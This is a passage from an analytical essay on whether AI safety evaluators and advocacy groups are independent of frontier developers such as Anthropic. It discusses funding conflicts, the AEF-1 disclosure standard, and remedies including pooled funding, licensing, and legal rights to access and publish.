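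Constantin lists the center's supporting charges. The center is right that Anthropic weakened its responsible scaling policy in February. It also charges that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 did help soften the bill's enforcement, but the company then told the governor that the amended bill was probably worth its costs.

A nonprofit protecting Anthropic would not have published the statement the day before the company's share sale. The statement is weaker evidence that the center is independent of developers in general. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI in 2024, and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin signed the statement. Nobody has shown that xAI had any part in it, but xAI competes with Anthropic and could benefit from the statement.

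No signatory on the published list gave an affiliation with METR, GovAI, Encode or the Secure AI Project. Their absence is weak evidence of deference. METR has an obvious reason to stay out of campaigns against a company whose models it tests, as a financial auditor would. Encode had attacked Anthropic's bill a month earlier, so deference probably doesn't explain its absence.

### Using a company's vocabulary against it

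These fights show that the groups can take positions a developer dislikes, but they are much weaker evidence about where the groups got their concepts. In its complaint about the responsible scaling policy, for example, the center treated the original policy as the standard Anthropic failed to meet. Calvin and other critics of the draft bill wanted stricter evaluators and an easier way to block a model, but they largely accepted that the law should cover catastrophic risk, set thresholds and have outsiders review a company's own documents.

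A group can oppose a developer on every bill and still assume that the developer should write the first version of its own safety rules, just as a trade union can strike against an employer for years without questioning the idea of wages. An observer who only counted conflicts would miss the group's assumption because neither side argues about it.

These concepts aren't simply the developers' own, though, since Anthropic got the idea of responsible scaling from METR and Paul Christiano. A better test of independence is whether a group ever asks for something the shared framework leaves out. SB 1047's sponsors did this when they backed liability for harm and a new state agency. SB 53's sponsors asked for less, but they had just seen the governor veto the more ambitious bill.

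METR's position is the hardest to judge, since it helped invent the type of policy it now checks. It has no financial reason to defend the policies, but people get attached to their own ideas. An evaluator could find that a company followed its framework perfectly and never ask whether frameworks were the right approach.

### What could make evaluators more independent

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and is already fairly common. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman argues that the 19-page standard leaves large gaps. It covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but misses people who have just left or are about to join. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

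AEF-1 also does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them but could continue assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

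Better questions would fix most of these gaps, but disclosure would still let readers discount a finding without showing them by how much. It can also make candid evaluators easier to criticise. Gyges built much of the case against METR from METR's own admissions, and an evaluator that admitted nothing would have given critics less to quote.

A ban on developers' money removes the most direct pressure. METR has gone further than most by also refusing gifts from frontier companies' employees. Such rules make the field smaller. Transluce would have lost 38 per cent of its 2025 revenue under METR's rule. A group that bans cash can also still depend on developers through free tokens, donors who hold shares, and the need for access, which is METR's biggest dependence.

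Public or pooled funding would pay evaluators without making a developer their client. With a pool, several developers would pay into a fund and another body would choose the evaluators, so no company could punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the company announced this arrangement, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

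Evaluators that take government money can become dependent on the government instead. An administration could cut an evaluator's budget because its findings were embarrassing, or pressure the evaluator to be harsh on a company the administration disliked. METR's mix of donations and some income from the UK and the EU is probably safer than relying on one government, though it is harder to expand.

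**Licensing**, the approach the FRONTIER Act takes, is the only one of these remedies that could stop a bad evaluator from working. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Any evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its models would have difficulty meeting the operational criterion if it were applied strictly.

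Licensing evaluators doesn't settle who chooses them. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator a lab picks would probably be the government's only source of information from inside that lab. This is a strong argument for having a regulator assign evaluators, possibly at random, as Anthropic itself suggested in June. Licensing also has a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. If the regulator bases the licence on today's methods, it may shut out people who think those methods are wrong, and the groups that developed the methods would have an advantage.

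None of the four remedies directly gives an evaluator the right to see a model or publish what it finds. A legislature would have to grant those rights separately, with exceptions for information that could help an attacker or a competitor. An evaluator with those rights could accept a company's free tokens and still publish an unflattering claim, because the company could no longer respond by ending the evaluator's access.

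Intellectual dependence is harder to fix by law. The most practical step would be to fund work by people who start from other assumptions, such as the researchers at AI Now or engineers from aviation and nuclear power, and to consult them before drafting a bill. They might still recommend published frameworks.
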